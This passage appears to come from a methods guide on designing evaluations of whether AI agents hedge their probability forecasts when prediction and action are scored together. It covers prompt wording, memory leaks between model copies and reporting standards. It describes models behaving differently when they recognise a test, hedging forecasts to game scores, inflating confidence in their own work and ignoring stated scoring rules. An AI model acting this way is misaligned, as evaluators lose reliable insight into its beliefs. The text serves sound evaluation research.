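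If she had run only the arm with both tasks scored, she would have seen an average forecast of 60% when 70% of days were dry, and might have concluded that the agent was 10 points too pessimistic. Scoring the tasks together accounts for 6 of those points. Having to act may account for 1 more, and the remaining 3 appear even when the agent only predicts.

### Wording the question

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by as much as the hedging that an evaluator hopes to detect. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models for their confidence in the same 99 answers, using equivalent questions with different wording. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers. The evaluator should therefore use exactly the same question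 in every arm. Repeating the evaluation with a second wording would show whether the differences between arms depend on how the question is worded.

The question must also make clear what the model is predicting. An agent's chance of success can depend on its next action, the number of steps left and whether it or another agent will continue the work. The question in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) states the number of steps left, assumes that the same agent will continue after a particular action and asks for the chance of success, "not the probability of choosing the action".

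When the agent can influence the result, the evaluator can ask for the agent's expected score instead of its chance of reaching a pass mark, for the reasons Pęski and Stewart give. Either question would be safe for the market stall because the agent cannot change the weather.

A model's forecast can also depend on who appears to have done the work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same answer either as the model's own or as part of the user's message, then asks the model how likely the answer is to be right. In a comparison by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates were 23 points higher for patches written by the same model than for patches from another company's model, while Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were 19 points higher for GPT's patches than for its own. The same model may therefore give a different forecast when it is shown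 the agent's work as a separate reviewer than when it is asked in a copy of the agent's own conversation.

She should also compare forecasts made at the same stage of a task. Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts during the agents' work and found that Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% when a run was a quarter complete to 17% when it was three-quarters complete. It fell by similar amounts in successful and unsuccessful runs. If she asked for forecasts later in one arm than in another, this decline could look like hedging.

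### Whether to announce a score

Yamin and colleagues point out that it is hard to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model predicts can leave out the score to avoid giving the model a reason to hedge. She needs a score to test for hedging, or if the model will be scored when people use it.

Models may ignore the score even when the prompt explains it. In one condition, Zhang and colleagues told agents that a correct answer earned 1 point and each search subtracted 0.05 points. These scoring rules changed the average success rates of four open models by less than one percentage point compared with a prompt that only limited the number of steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the same scoring rules by answering almost every question, whatever its searches had found.

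The evaluator should therefore check separately whether the agent responds to each score. Changing the price of bread tested whether the market agent cared about points for its action. To test whether it cares about points for accuracy, she could temporarily replace the quadratic rule with the absolute-distance rule, which rewards forecasts of 0% or 100%. If its forecasts did not change, a later finding of no hedging would be weak evidence of how it would behave when accuracy mattered. The agent could also fail this test because it did not work out the best answer, so she should read its reasoning as well as its forecasts.

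A random draw may have little effect on a model that receives no payment. A model that maximises its average points has no reason to hedge in either arm, so both arms should give the same results. The results should differ only if the model is risk-averse about points or has to reach a threshold such as a pass mark.

In the earlier coordination game with a pass mark of one point, an agent that gives one A and one B always passes when both tasks count. If only one task, drawn at random, counts, those answers pass 50% of the time, while answering A twice passes 60% of the time. The draw removes the reason to hedge, whatever the model's attitude to risk. A developer could reward only the drawn task during training, which would test whether the model learns to hedge from its rewards.

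The evaluator should carry out any draw she announces. She should also keep the explanation short and similar in length across the arms, since Danz and colleagues found that detailed information about payments made people's reports less truthful.

### Memory, shared habits and recognising a test

Deleting a copy does not help if it has already saved its answer somewhere the original can find it. Some agents keep notes between sessions or use a memory service outside the conversation. The evaluator can test for leaks by giving a copy a harmless made-up fact, deleting the copy and later asking another copy of the original about it. If the second copy reports the fact, the arms of the evaluation are not separate.

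Even fully separate copies of a model do not give independent opinions. Meyer and colleagues had each model answer the same question three more times. All three new answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Smolin and Wilder found that the forecasts a model gave after one line of reasoning helped predict its decisions after another. This similarity makes comparisons between arms more precise, but asking more copies does not correct a mistake they all share. A different model can provide a second opinion about the event, but not about what the first model believed.

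A copy of the model that only predicts could also hedge if its prompt mentions that another copy is acting and that their points will be added together, because it then has the same reason to insure against a bad result as an agent that does both. The prompt should therefore mention only the predictor's own score. Scoring the forecast and the action on different items would not fully solve the problem, because the model may be unsure about something that affects both.

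A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that thinks its work is real. A prompt with two scoring rules and a random draw looks more like an experiment than a simple instruction to act, so models may recognise the test more often in some arms than in others, which could distort the comparisons. The evaluator can describe points in every arm and count how often the model mentions being tested in its reasoning. If those mentions are much more common in one arm, she can't tell whether the scoring or the suspicion caused a difference in behaviour. Models do not always write down such suspicions, so a low count is only weak evidence that they had none.

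### What to report

Current guidance covers much of this, but not all. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft with advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results for language models and agents. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of government institutes completed its first guidance in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to define what they are measuring, consider whether they have enough items and record every change to the procedure. *Best Practice* leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, methods specific to agents and the interpretation of results, all of which matter in a study of hedging.

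*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for reports on agents. The standard includes the exact model, its prompts, memory and tools, how the environment is reset, and the results of repeated trials. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks how evaluators deal with the risk that some results are never made public.

Selective reporting is a particular danger with four arms, because an evaluator can choose which of many differences to report. Zhang and colleagues settled on their main measure only after seeing some results, so they registered it and tested it again on 300 new questions. Their design is the closest precedent for the one described here. It includes agents that act without being asked any questions, copies that answer questions, and agents that see their own judgments, but none of its prompts offers points for an accurate forecast.

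Unreadable answers can also distort a comparison. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if the model gave a readable answer to all 16 of their questions. This rule excluded no cases for GPT-5.6 Terra, but it excluded 37% of the Werewolf games for Llama 3.1 70B. If one arm produces more unreadable answers than another, excluding the affected cases could create a difference between the cases that remain in each arm.

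A report on an evaluation that combines predictions and actions should therefore include:

- the exact model version, its settings and the dates of the runs
- the full prompt for each arm, including the order of the questions
- what each copy contained, which tools it could use and how the evaluator checked for leaks through memory
- the event the model predicted, and whether the agent could influence it
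- the points the prompt announced, the points the evaluator actually awarded and how she made any random draw
- evidence that the model responded to points for its actions and for its accuracy
- the main comparisons and sample size she chose in advance, and any she added later
- the number of items, the number of runs per item and the number of unusable answers in each arm
- average actions and forecasts in every arm, with intervals for the differences and the actual results
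- how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test in each arm
- the individual answers, where she can safely publish them
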